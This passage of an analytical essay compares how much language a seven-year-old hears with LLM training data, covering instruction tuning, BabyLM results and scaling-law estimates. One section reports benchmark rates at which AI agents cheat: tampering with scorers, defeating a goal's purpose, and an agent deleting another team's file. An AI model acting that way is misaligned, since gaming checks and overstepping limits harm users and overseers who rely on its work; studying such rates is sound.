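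Tuning seems superficial in getting a model to respond at all, which takes very little data, but less so in making it reliable. A defender of the hypothesis could say that the extra examples only make an ability the model already has more dependable, but dependability is most of what matters in instruction following. If a model can respect a word limit but does so only 60% of the time, training that raises its pass rate to 99% does far more than change its style.

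### When the training rewards something else

Post-training can also make a model worse at following instructions. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 23 reasoning models on MathIF, a set of 420 maths problems ranging from primary-school exercises to international competition questions. Each problem has one to three added constraints, such as using no commas, answering in Chinese or ending with a particular phrase.

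The best model, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, had a per-instruction pass rate of 67% and an all-instruction pass rate of 51%. Larger models did not always do better. Within the Qwen3 family, the all-instruction rate was 28% at 0.6 billion parameters, 44% at 4 billion, 38% at 8 billion, 51% at 14 billion and 44% at 32 billion. With only 420 problems, some of this variation may be due to chance. But another 32-billion-parameter model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, scored only 15%, which is too low to be due to chance.

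To see what training for maths does, Fu and colleagues took four Qwen2.5 models and trained them in several ways. In some runs the models copied 18,000 worked solutions from a stronger model. In others they learned by reinforcement, with a reward for the right final answer. The general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters changed the most:

| Training for maths | All-instruction pass rate | Maths score |
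|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Copying solutions | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Copying, then reinforcement | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Reinforcement only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| Reinforcement with a small reward for layout | 14.5% | 24.8% |

This model's maths score more than doubled, while its instruction-following fell by half. The other three models are weaker evidence because they started with all-instruction pass rates of about 10%, and the largest drop among them was nine problems out of 420. One of them improved slightly when the reward covered layout. Fu and colleagues fairly call the overall decline slight but consistent, though one model accounts for most of it.

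None of these runs rewarded a model for meeting the user's constraints. A model that solved the problem but ignored a ban on commas got full marks, so it had no incentive to keep obeying instructions. The results therefore don't show that reasoning and obedience have to conflict. In the experiments by Camassa and Shiller, written reasoning made models much better at resisting a misleading pattern. The layout reward in the last row, which gave a model 0.1 for marking off its reasoning from its answer, recovered most of the lost obedience but lowered maths performance. Checking the constraints as well as the answer would be a more direct remedy, but Fu and colleagues don't report trying it.

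In one test, shorter reasoning improved instruction-following but lowered maths scores. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model was limited to 1,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, its all-instruction rate rose from 17% to 19%, but its maths score fell from 36% to 29%. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, its all-instruction rate fell to 14% and its maths score rose to 40%.

Repeating the user's constraints just before a model finished reasoning worked better. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model then followed every instruction in 59% of its responses, up from 44%, although its share of correct answers fell from 70% to 64%. Models also followed formatting rules once the prompt made them more prominent. Both results suggest that models lose track of constraints rather than misunderstand them. Fu and colleagues think that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. Harder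 problems also produce longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain the lower compliance, but compliance fell on easy problems too when the experimenters forced a model to keep thinking.

Training that checks only the final answer does even less to teach a model to follow instructions about its reasoning. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested instructions such as reasoning in a particular language or within a length limit. The best openly available model it tested complied in fewer than a quarter of cases, and compliance fell as problems got harder.

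### Cheating rates among current models

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to pass the check without doing the job, which is called reward hacking. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* of how often 20 models did this while working as agents. Averaged over 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

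At the other end of the range, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, told to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was using. That is a serious failure, but it is a failure to follow instructions only if someone had told the agent to leave such files alone.

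The scores are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, though Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself. Neither the imprecision nor Gray Swan's business with developers comes close to explaining a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

The companies at both ends of that gap keep their models' sizes secret, so the gap doesn't prove that training matters more than size. "Flash" is Google's name for its faster, cheaper models, so Gemini 3.8 Flash may well be smaller than Astra, but Sol is also cheaper than Astra and cheats almost as rarely. The models also differ in many ways besides size. The tracker does show that a capable model released in 2026 can still cheat most of the time.

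### Whether a new training signal counts as scaling

OpenAI made InstructGPT by keeping GPT-3's design and changing what the training rewarded, so it is not an example of scale alone. It does count as scaling if the term includes more training of any kind. By that broader definition, the gains from thousands of extra examples in the experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues also look like scaling.

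Anna Rogers, who studies language technology, thinks the looser sense hides the role of human knowledge. Her 2026 ICLR Blogposts essay, *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, responds to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's well-known "bitter lesson" that general methods which use more computation eventually beat methods into which researchers build their own knowledge. Rogers argues that even in language models, which look like a perfect example, the human knowledge is still there but has moved from the program into the training data.

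Sutton's argument starts from chess and Go, where a computer can produce as many games as it needs by playing itself, whereas text has to be written by somebody. Developers also select training data to raise scores on particular tests, which Rogers compares to the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand. She expects this to cover common requests well but miss many rare ones without anyone knowing, leaving developers to fix failures one at a time. Sutton has said that language models are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge".

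The 40 contractors behind InstructGPT fit this description better than automatic checks do. A program can produce endless requests with word limits and banned letters, and mark the responses. In slides for a talk on the essay, Rogers accepts that artificial examples can teach a model the form of a task, though not new facts. Many constraints are about form, so once someone has written the checker, more computation can replace more human work. For an instruction such as "be tactful", people still have to judge the result or train a model to imitate their judgement.

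The argument from the child is half right. GPT-3 lacked something that more text of the same kind was not supplying, but the missing element was a training signal, which OpenAI provided with tens of thousands of examples and no new learning algorithm.

That is reassuring only if training on some instructions carries over to others. An earlier essay by Patel, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for single skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this work would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job. Companies may just want those skills sooner, but the spending suggests that they don't expect general training to deliver every skill they need.

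## How much language a seven-year-old has had, and what models learn from as much

Children get most of their language from speech, although the argument from the child starts with the few books a seven-year-old has read. At Frank's soft upper bound of a million words a month, a child has heard 84 million words by her seventh birthday. Three hundred picture books of 1,000 words each, read aloud to her once, would add 300,000 words, less than 0.4% of the total. Reading every book ten times would bring that to 3 million, under 4%.

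Books probably teach children more than their share of the words suggests. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) point out in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* that books can have a richer vocabulary and grammar than the speech children hear. But counting only books would still leave out nearly all of the language a child receives.

### Counting the words

Home recordings give lower averages than Frank's upper bound of 84 million words. For *Growing Up in a Digital World*, researchers recorded the surroundings of 84 two-year-olds and used software to count the adults' words. The average was 17,267 words a day, and the range was 4,228 to 34,418. At the highest rate, a child would hear 88 million words in seven years, which is close to Frank's upper bound.

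This is consistent with a larger project, *Mapping the Early Language Environment Using All-Day Recordings and Automated Analysis* (Gilkerson and Richards, 2017), which collected 3,213 twelve-hour recordings of children aged 2 to 48 months. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) cites the project for the estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) uses an average of 1,537 words an hour for speech addressed to children, or about 561,000 a month.

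The table extends these rates to age seven and compares the totals with the 36 trillion tokens, or about 27 trillion words, used to train Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

| Estimate | Words a month | Words by age seven | Qwen3's text is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 1,000,000 | 84 million | 320,000 times |
| High yearly estimate | 583,000 | 49 million | 550,000 times |
| Average speech addressed to children | 561,000 | 47 million | 570,000 times |
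| Average for the 84 two-year-olds | 525,000 | 44 million | 610,000 times |
| Low yearly estimate | 167,000 | 14 million | 1.9 million times |
| Lower bound | 100,000 | 8.4 million | 3.2 million times |

These totals are based on a constant rate over seven years, which leaves out school, television and the child's own reading. Published estimates also vary widely. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) lists three ranges for the words a child hears by age five: 15 to 55 million, 10 to 35 million and 6 to 60 million. But even with a tenfold error, the gap would be more than 30,000-fold.

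The gap is smaller for some other models. *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of up to 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3, about 130,000 times the child's upper bound. Frank puts GPT-3's training text at 500 billion tokens, about 4,500 times that bound. InstructGPT, the tuned version of GPT-3, could follow many instructions with that much pretraining. The 320,000-fold gap therefore reflects how much text a company chose to use, and a model may need far less to follow simple instructions.

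At the low end, Frank estimates that children in homes with little conversation may hear only 100,000 words a month, and points out that they can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. A child therefore doesn't need 84 million words to be able to follow new instructions.

### What seven-year-olds get wrong

People who make this argument also assume that a seven-year-old follows instructions well, usually without giving a failure rate. Fluent speech is a poor guide to how well a child follows instructions. Capone, Bondielli and Lenci (2025), in *CLASS-IT*, cite developmental research in which many children up to the age of nine spoke fluently but struggled to use words such as "because" and "although" when a task required them. The children relied on "and" to express many different relations between events.

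Some children of that age also had trouble telling a story from a series of pictures. Their stories often lacked a clear beginning, development and ending. A seven-year-old who is asked for a story with all three may therefore fail, even though she understands the request.

Following spoken instructions also takes memory. A child who hears "put the red cup in the box, then sit down" has to remember the second step while she carries out the first. Her mistakes would compound with each added step, as a model's do. If she got each step right 95% of the time, she would complete both steps in 90% of attempts, but a list of six steps in only 74%. A longer list also gives her more to remember, so her success rate on each step would probably fall too.

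Children have trouble suppressing habits too, which is why Simon Says works as a game. Players must ignore any order that doesn't begin with "Simon says", but they often obey it anyway. Models make a similar mistake when they follow a stray instruction in a document they were told only to translate.

A seven-year-old also couldn't meet many of the requests that models fail, such as writing a text with an exact number of characters, so these failures don't show that a child can do something a model can't.

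The closest machine equivalent to the red cup is a command to a robot. The child seems to have an advantage there, because the robot-steering models in *RoboFollow* did badly when commands differed from familiar ones. Vasileva's models succeeded about 90% of the time on a written request to leave out one particular word, which some seven-year-olds could manage. Someone would have to give children the same test to show that they are more reliable at this.

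Children usually get more help as well. Frank notes that researchers tend to test children on simple tasks with plenty of support, but test models on complex reasoning. Most experiments with children also use more than language, such as objects or pictures. An adult who sees a child hesitate can repeat the instruction or point to an object, whereas a model taking an automated test usually has only the prompt.

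The assumption about children is therefore safest for short, concrete requests with an adult nearby. It becomes doubtful when a request is long or goes against a habit, and models often fail on such requests too.

### Giving a model a child's ration

Researchers can also train a model on only as much language as a child gets. The BabyLM Challenge has invited teams to do this every year since 2023. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) set out the current rules in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*. One track allows 10 million words and another allows 100 million, close to the lower and upper bounds for a seven-year-old.

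The organisers' 100-million-word collection contains about 28 million words of conversation with children, 26 million from children's stories, 22 million from film subtitles and 15 million from a simplified English Wikipedia. Most of the rest is adult conversation. Teams can replace any of this with other text if they stay within the limit.

A model's training still differs a good deal from a childhood. A child hears most sentences once, but a model in the challenge can usually go through its text ten times, and until 2025 there was no limit. Some successful teams also used little speech. According to Bazin and colleagues, transcribed speech made up only about 19% of the 2024 winner's training text, and one of the 2025 winners trained on no speech addressed to children.

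The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the cats are asleep" and "the cats is asleep". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Other tests use the same method to check whether a model gives plausible events a higher probability than implausible ones, or whether it applies the properties of a group of animals to a particular kind within it.

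In the test closest to following a child's instructions, the model reads about objects being moved into and out of numbered boxes, then must choose what a box contains at the end. There are five answers to choose from, so guessing would score about 20% (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*).

### Results in 2025 and 2026

The best methods have changed the training task or the model's design. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, learned both to predict the next token and to fill in missing tokens from the words on either side. A 2025 winner concentrated on missing tokens that the model predicted poorly. Many teams ordered the text from easy to hard, but this has not consistently helped.

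Progress on the language tasks was modest in 2025. Charpentier and colleagues report that the winner of the 10-million-word track averaged 58.3, compared with 57.3 for the best version of GPT-BERT that the organisers trained for comparison. In the 100-million-word track, the winner averaged 58.4, well below the best GPT-BERT's 63.0.

Two papers report 2026 leaderboard scores for models trained on 10 million words. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) gives July scores for its own model and two that the organisers trained. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives scores for a model that ranked eighth of 127 on grammar.

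| Test | Guessing | Scores of these models |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence | 50% | 65–72% |
| Choosing the plausible event | 50% | 49–53% |
| Applying a group's properties to its members | 50% | 51–52% |
| Tracking what is in each box | 20% | 16–19% |

The models had clearly learned some grammar, but they did little better than chance on the other three tests. A child who couldn't keep track of what was in the box would have trouble with many ordinary instructions.

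These grammar scores are also lower than GPT-BERT's in 2024, which were 81% with 10 million words and 86% with 100 million. The limit on repetition probably explains part of the drop, since the organisers found that more computation was associated with better results in 2024. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score in the new multilingual track in May 2026 was 80.75%, from a model trained on about 100 million words.

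### How much grammar the models learn

The organisers and their critics disagree about what these results show. Wilcox and colleagues, who ran the first challenge, conclude that models can learn robust rules of grammar and meaning from a human amount of text. Some of the best early models scored within a few percentage points of people on grammar judgements.

Bazin and colleagues are less impressed, because no model in their review reached human-level performance on BLiMP, which they take to be about 90%. Individual raters chose the intended answer roughly that often, and their combined judgements scored 96%. Children process grammar much as adults do by about age five, after hearing some 50 million words, so adult scores are a reasonable standard.

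The models do worse on rarer constructions. To turn "the boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front. A learner who always moved the first "is" would say "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" Linguists have long argued that children hear too few examples to work out such rules without inborn constraints on grammar, a claim known as the poverty of the stimulus.

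*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* tested models on constructions of this kind. Bazin and colleagues report that a version of GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65% overall but hardly beat chance at forming questions. Training on 50 million words did not help with questions. They conclude that these results do not refute the argument for inborn constraints, but don't claim that the failures prove it.

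Both readings can be right, because common grammatical patterns seem to take much less data to learn than rare ones. The scores also overstate the models' grasp of grammar, because a model only has to choose the better of two sentences, whereas a person can often tell that a single sentence is wrong without seeing the correct version.

In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on transcripts from 20 English-speaking families, whose everyday life was recorded from the child's point of view. The largest family's transcripts had about 725,000 tokens and all 20 together had 2.8 million, far less than a seven-year-old has heard.

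Models trained on one family's transcripts averaged about 55% on a simple grammar test. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on all the transcripts reached 67%, but its score on everyday knowledge stayed at 50%, the same as guessing. Variety alone didn't explain the improvement in grammar, because models trained on a mixture from 20 families did no better than models trained on the same amount of text from the largest family.

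A transcript leaves out much of what made the words meaningful to the child, such as the cup on the table when someone said "cup". The poor scores on knowledge therefore show what these models learned from words without the surrounding context that children always have.

### Whether any of these models follow instructions

No BabyLM model has shown that it can follow instructions as a seven-year-old does, and the challenge hardly tests for it. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the official 2026 tests, and none requires a model to carry out a new request. Most compare the probabilities a model assigns to ready-made answers. In the others, researchers first train the model further on many examples of a task, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and then test it on that task.

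The organisers use this extra training because the models are poor at in-context learning, or picking up a task from the prompt without changing their parameters. Charpentier and colleagues looked into replacing the training with written prompts but concluded that the models had seen too little text. They cite earlier work on induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier pattern in the prompt and continue it. In that work, induction heads appeared only after a model had processed 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

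A seven-year-old's 84 million words come to about 112 million tokens, so even the lower figure is 22 times as much. Ten passes through 100 million words come to only about 1.3 billion tokens, so repetition doesn't make up the difference. A better training method might produce the same ability from less text, and Choshen and colleagues still invite teams to look for one.

Capone and colleagues tried instruction tuning on two models, with 100 and 140 million parameters, that they had trained on about 91 million words. They tuned the models on nearly 39,000 exchanges from recorded conversations, on questions and answers that a larger model had written from simplified Wikipedia articles, or on both.

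The tuning brought small improvements when the models were then trained further on a particular task, but no clear benefit without that training. Capone and colleagues suggest that small models may become too specialised in answering questions or holding a conversation, and lose some of their general command of language. They did not test conversation or free writing, so their models might have become better at responding to requests in ways the scores did not measure.

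Llama-2-7B could answer ordinary requests after tuning on poems alone, but only because of what it had learned in pretraining. A model pretrained on only as much language as a seven-year-old has had may not have much ability for tuning to bring out.

Understanding a request also requires working out what the speaker means. Charpentier and colleagues describe a study of the unstated rules of conversation, such as giving a listener enough information. Models trained on 100 million words were far worse than children at noticing when someone broke these rules, though they improved with more text.

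Feedback from a teacher model has not solved the problem so far. The 2025 challenge had a separate track in which a larger model could correct or grade a smaller one. The winning team had its model complete stories, and a Llama model graded them for coherence, readability and creativity. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry in this track beat the models in the ordinary 100-million-word track.

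These results support the claim that models trained with current methods need more language than a child does to learn to follow instructions, but a direct test would be stronger evidence. Someone could give a tuned BabyLM model and a group of seven-year-olds the same short written requests, in words they both know, and count how often each succeeds.

### Whether simpler text would help

Perhaps the models need easier text rather than more text. That idea became popular after the release of TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by a large language model. Very small models trained on it could produce surprisingly coherent stories, and some researchers suggested that the simple language was the reason.

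In *Readability ≠ Learnability* (October 2025), Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick tested this. They had a Llama model write one set of stories with a child's vocabulary and another with words for college-educated adults. The instructions for both sets had the same structure and asked for the same features, such as dialogue and twist endings. They then trained models with up to 33 million parameters on about a billion tokens of each set.

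The models trained on adult stories became about as coherent as those trained on children's stories, and did so sooner. After one pass through the adult text, they scored above 85 out of 100 for coherence. The models trained on children's stories started lower and needed more passes to catch up.

How often the text repeated the same short sequences of words mattered more. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick counted the different sequences in each collection and compared the coherence of each model's writing with that of its training text. Models trained on the repetitive artificial stories nearly matched the coherence of their training text. Those trained on more varied web pages fell further short, even though the pages were about as easy to read as the adult stories.

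The experiment is good evidence that easy reading is not the explanation, because it varied the vocabulary while keeping the form of the stories much the same. Its evidence for repetition is less direct, because the web pages were also less coherent than the stories and covered far more subjects, and either difference could have made them harder to learn from. A Llama model also judged the coherence of stories that another Llama model had written, which may have favoured that style.

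Other evidence also suggests that child-style language gives these models no special advantage. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models got the same grammar score whether they trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or the same amount of Wikipedia. In another comparison, training on a collection with more speech worked better than training on Wikipedia, so the effect is inconsistent.

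An earlier study, *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models* (2024), had seemed more favourable to simple text. Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues filtered ordinary web pages and books, keeping passages written almost entirely with a vocabulary of about 21,000 words found in conversations with children. They trained a 165-million-parameter model on these passages and tested it on tasks that used the same vocabulary. It averaged 64%, compared with 62% for an ordinary model with a billion parameters and 45% for guessing.

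On the original tests, with no limit on vocabulary, the smaller model's average fell to 56% and the larger one's was 61%. The simple text had narrowed the task enough for a small model to do it well. That is useful for someone building a cheap model for a narrow purpose, but Muckatira and colleagues trained the model on 22 billion tokens, almost 200 times what a seven-year-old has heard.

The TinyStories-style models trained on a billion tokens, about nine times the upper bound for a seven-year-old, and saw them ten times. They also did badly on prompts unlike their training stories. Continuing a familiar kind of story is much easier than carrying out an instruction that could be about anything.

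### Children learn faster as they go

Comparing total word counts treats every word as equally useful to a learner. In his 2026 study, Frank found that this is wrong for children. He used vocabulary checklists that parents had filled in at least three times for each of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. He then fitted a model in which

odds that a child says a word = c × age^κ

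Here c depends on the child and the word, and κ measures how quickly learning speeds up. If κ were 1, the odds would grow in proportion to the language the child had heard. Frank's estimates of κ for the five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3.

Between 18 and 24 months, a child's total experience grows by a third. Suppose she has a 9% chance of saying a particular word at 18 months. Her chance at 24 months would be about 12% if κ were 1, but about 68% at 10.6. In Frank's example, a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can repeat "ibex" after hearing it a few times at the zoo.

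Frank trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of conversation with children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. Their learning of individual words did not speed up (κ was close to 1). Each tenfold increase in text, whatever the starting amount, removed about half of the prediction error that more text could remove. Scaling laws describe the same kind of steady improvement in much larger models.

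The comparison is indirect because the checklists record which words a child says, while the test for models measures how well they predict words. Some of the children's acceleration may come from getting better at speaking. The data also stop at age three, so they don't show how quickly a seven-year-old learns. But the difference is very large, and it appeared even when the models trained on the kind of language children hear.

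## Why children need less data than language models

By the highest estimate, a seven-year-old has heard 84 million words, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 320,000 times as much text. People have attributed children's need for less data to evolution, the senses, children's freedom to choose what they learn, the size of the brain and the way it learns.

More than one of these explanations can be right, and their effects would multiply. Five advantages that each cut the data needed by a factor of about 13 would account for the whole gap, so an explanation can matter even if its own factor is far below 320,000. Brain size matters most to the dispute over scale, because it is the only one of these advantages that developers could copy just by building bigger models.

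### Evolution as earlier training

A language model starts with random parameters, whereas a baby's brain comes from hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Evolution may have done for the child what most of pretraining does for the model, in which case comparing a childhood with a pretraining run leaves out most of the child's training.

Patel objects in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the genome is too small. It has about 3 billion base pairs of four possible kinds, so each stores two bits and the total is 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. (Patel gives 3 gigabytes, but the smaller figure strengthens his point.) The brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, so even a genome that described nothing else would have only one bit for roughly every 17,000 synapses. The parameters of a leading model fill terabytes, so evolution can't have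 handed down anything like a trained network.

Patel suggests that evolution found good settings and goals for learning, which it could have handed down compactly. For example, a tendency to attend to whatever is surprising needs little storage but affects what a child learns from every waking hour.

Knoche, who argued in a 2026 essay that most of the gap disappears when examined closely, considers curiosity the best-supported example. Programs that learn to play video games used to fail at Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player scores only after a long series of correct moves. Later programs that earned an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations beat the standard human score.

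A short set of rules can also help a language model learn faster. Knoche cites an experiment in which models first trained on 160 million tokens of wordless grid patterns generated by simple rules, then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. That is a real gain from almost no stored information, but it is far smaller than the factor of 320,000.

Gwern Branwen doubts that people inherit much ready-made skill. Some prey animals can run within hours of birth, while a human baby needs more than 5,000 hours before it can crawl. Crawling also depends on muscles and balance, so this is weak evidence about language. The genome is too small to hold a large body of knowledge, but nobody has measured how much data an inherited head start could save.

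### What the senses add

Words are a small part of what a child takes in. Knoche estimates that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits a second. At that rate, a child who has been awake for 200 million seconds by age 12 has received 2.4 quadrillion bits. Forty trillion text tokens, at about four bits each, hold 160 trillion bits. By this count, the child has had 15 times as much data as a model trained on that text.

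Patel also counted sensory input and estimated only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, about a thousandth of what a leading model gets. At four bits a token, Knoche's total would be 600 trillion tokens. The estimates differ by a factor of thousands because most visual input repeats what came a moment earlier, and nobody knows how much of it to count. Knoche removes only some of this repetition. Gwern considers the raw figure meaningless because someone looking at a computer screen receives many nearly identical signals. He says attempts to measure how much information an image contains usually give a few hundred or a few thousand tokens.

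People who lack a sense provide a better test than these estimates. Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher who replied to Knoche's essay, estimates that vision supplies more than 99% of the data the brain receives, but says that people born blind, and people who are both deaf and blind, are about as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense is directly relevant. Patel makes the same argument, and neither cites a study. Gwern says that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks, although their general reasoning is often normal.

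This is a strong objection to the idea that children learn quickly because they take in so much sensory data. It is less relevant to the kind of experience they have, since a blind child can still hold the cup while someone says "cup". Patel also argues that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. But signing is language too, and a child in a family of fluent signers may see as much of it as a hearing child hears speech.

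Developers have tried giving models something like senses, and the results count against this explanation. According to Gwern, adding images to the training data has not greatly changed how quickly models improve with more data, and training on robot data has not helped with other tasks. Instead, models trained on text have made robots better.

### Choosing what to learn

Children can ask questions and explore, while a model in pretraining takes whatever text comes next. A learner who can choose what to observe may need much less data. Suppose she has to find the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material melts. She can narrow it down to one degree in ten tests if she always tests the middle of the remaining range. If somebody else picked the temperatures at random, she would need about 2,000 tests.

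Gwern accepts that this could in theory account for the entire gap, but doubts that children choose nearly well enough. They watch the same video hundreds of times. His mother says he spent weeks making Mario jump into the first pit of a video game because he liked the sound. These are anecdotes, and a child may notice something new on the tenth viewing. A proper test would compare what children learn from material they choose themselves with what they learn from the same material in a random order.

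Language models get something similar in reinforcement learning, where they learn from their own attempts. Patel points out that a common method has the model try each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice. So feedback on its own mistakes isn't enough to make a model learn as quickly as a person. But developers usually decide which tasks the model practises, so the comparison doesn't show how much a model would gain from choosing its own.

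### How much data a bigger model could save

Larger models need less text to reach a given loss, and the brain may be larger than any model. It has an estimated 100 to 150 trillion synapses. Patel guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters, and Knoche uses a rumoured figure of 10 trillion for Claude Mythos. Nobody knows whether one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, but if it is, the brain is 10 to 30 times as large as these models.

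Knoche thinks evolution could do better by growing a larger brain because a lifetime contains only so much experience. AI companies have had plenty of text but must pay for every parameter each time a model runs, so they have trained smaller models on more data. If Knoche is right, some of the gap between children and models would reflect the cost of running larger models rather than a difference in ability.

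The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues gives an estimate of how much text extra parameters could replace. It adds an error from limited parameters, N, and an error from limited training tokens, D, to the unavoidable error E:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. With a fixed budget, a 1% increase in parameters therefore means about 1% less text. The best balance is the point at which the benefit of the extra parameters exactly cancels the harm from the lost text:

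αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At that point A/N^α equals β/α times B/D^β, so the two errors together come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.

Now suppose the model has unlimited parameters. The error from limited parameters disappears, and the model can reach the same loss with less text, D′, as long as the error from limited text is no larger than the two errors were before:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

Solving for the saving gives

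D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the original values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5. The corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues give about 7. The result doesn't depend on the size of the budget, and it is close to the "factor of ~10" that Patel published in June 2026. Patel puts people's advantage at between thousands and millions of times, and concludes that they must be on "a different scaling curve altogether". An 8.5-fold saving would reduce the gap between Qwen3 and a seven-year-old from 320,000-fold to about 38,000-fold.

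### Testing the calculation

The result applies only to models with the best balance of parameters and text for their training budget. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 20 tokens per parameter, but *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts current practice at about 2,000 for models that must be cheap to run. Such a model has far more text than it can use well at its size, so extra parameters would save more data.

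The Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, for example, trained on 36 trillion tokens. The original formula puts its error from limited parameters at 0.144 and its error from limited text at 0.066. With unlimited parameters, it would need about 60 times less text to reach the same error, or about 600 billion tokens. With the corrected constants, the reduction is about 220-fold. Patel's factor of ten is much too low for a model like this one. But 600 billion tokens is still more than 5,000 times what a seven-year-old has heard.

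Hoffmann and colleagues also tested nothing close to unlimited parameters, and the formula seems to have the wrong shape when text is scarce. It implies that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked this with models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and 100 to 400 million tokens of text, which could be repeated many times during training. Larger models gained more from extra text, which makes sense because a small model soon runs out of capacity to use it.

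Xu and colleagues propose a formula that combines the two errors before raising them to a power, with U for the number of different tokens:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

They fitted both formulas to the models trained on up to 300 million tokens and predicted the loss of those trained on 400 million. The new formula's typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the old one. The outer power doesn't affect the best balance between parameters and text, so the derivation works as before if we leave out the penalty for repeated reading. With the exponents that Xu and colleagues found, 0.796 for parameters and 0.697 for text, unlimited parameters would reduce the text needed by a factor of only about 2.5. These are very small models, but on this evidence Patel's factor of ten may even overstate how much text a larger model can save.

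The derivation also keeps the training method fixed, which is its most serious limitation. Kim and colleagues gave models 200 million tokens of web text and as much computation as they could use. With the usual method, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, probably because it had memorized the repeated text. The researchers then used up to 30 times the usual weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero and so makes memorizing harder. After that, every increase in model size helped. They estimate that a model trained this way with unlimited parameters would do as well as the best model trained the usual way on 2.29 times as much text.

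Training several models separately and averaging their predictions saved more data. An unlimited number of models of unlimited size would cut the data needed by an estimated factor of 5.17, and five real models with 1.4 billion parameters each cut it by a factor of 3.75. The extra size was needed mainly for learning. Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model on text written jointly by eight models of that size, and it kept 83% of the benefit.

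Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) also found in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that training repeatedly on the same text eventually harms a model. They conclude that beyond that point, developers should use their computation on a larger model instead. Strong weight decay removes about 70% of the penalty from repetition. *NanoGPT Slowrun* (qlabs.sh, 2026) describes the largest data saving so far on a collection about the size of a child's language exposure. Ten 1.8-billion-parameter models were each trained on 100 million tokens, and their combined predictions matched those of an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens.

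| Estimate | Reduction in text needed |
|---|---|
| Unlimited parameters, original formula, balanced model | 8.5-fold |
| Same, for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model | about 60-fold |
| Unlimited parameters, formula of Xu and colleagues | about 2.5-fold |
| Unlimited parameters and strong weight decay, Kim and colleagues | 2.29-fold |
| Same, with many models averaged | 5.17-fold |
| Ten real models averaged, qlabs.sh | 10-fold |

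These figures start from different baselines, so they can't simply be multiplied. But they show that extra parameters can hurt under one training method and help under another. The limit Patel calculated depends on the training method as much as on the model's size.

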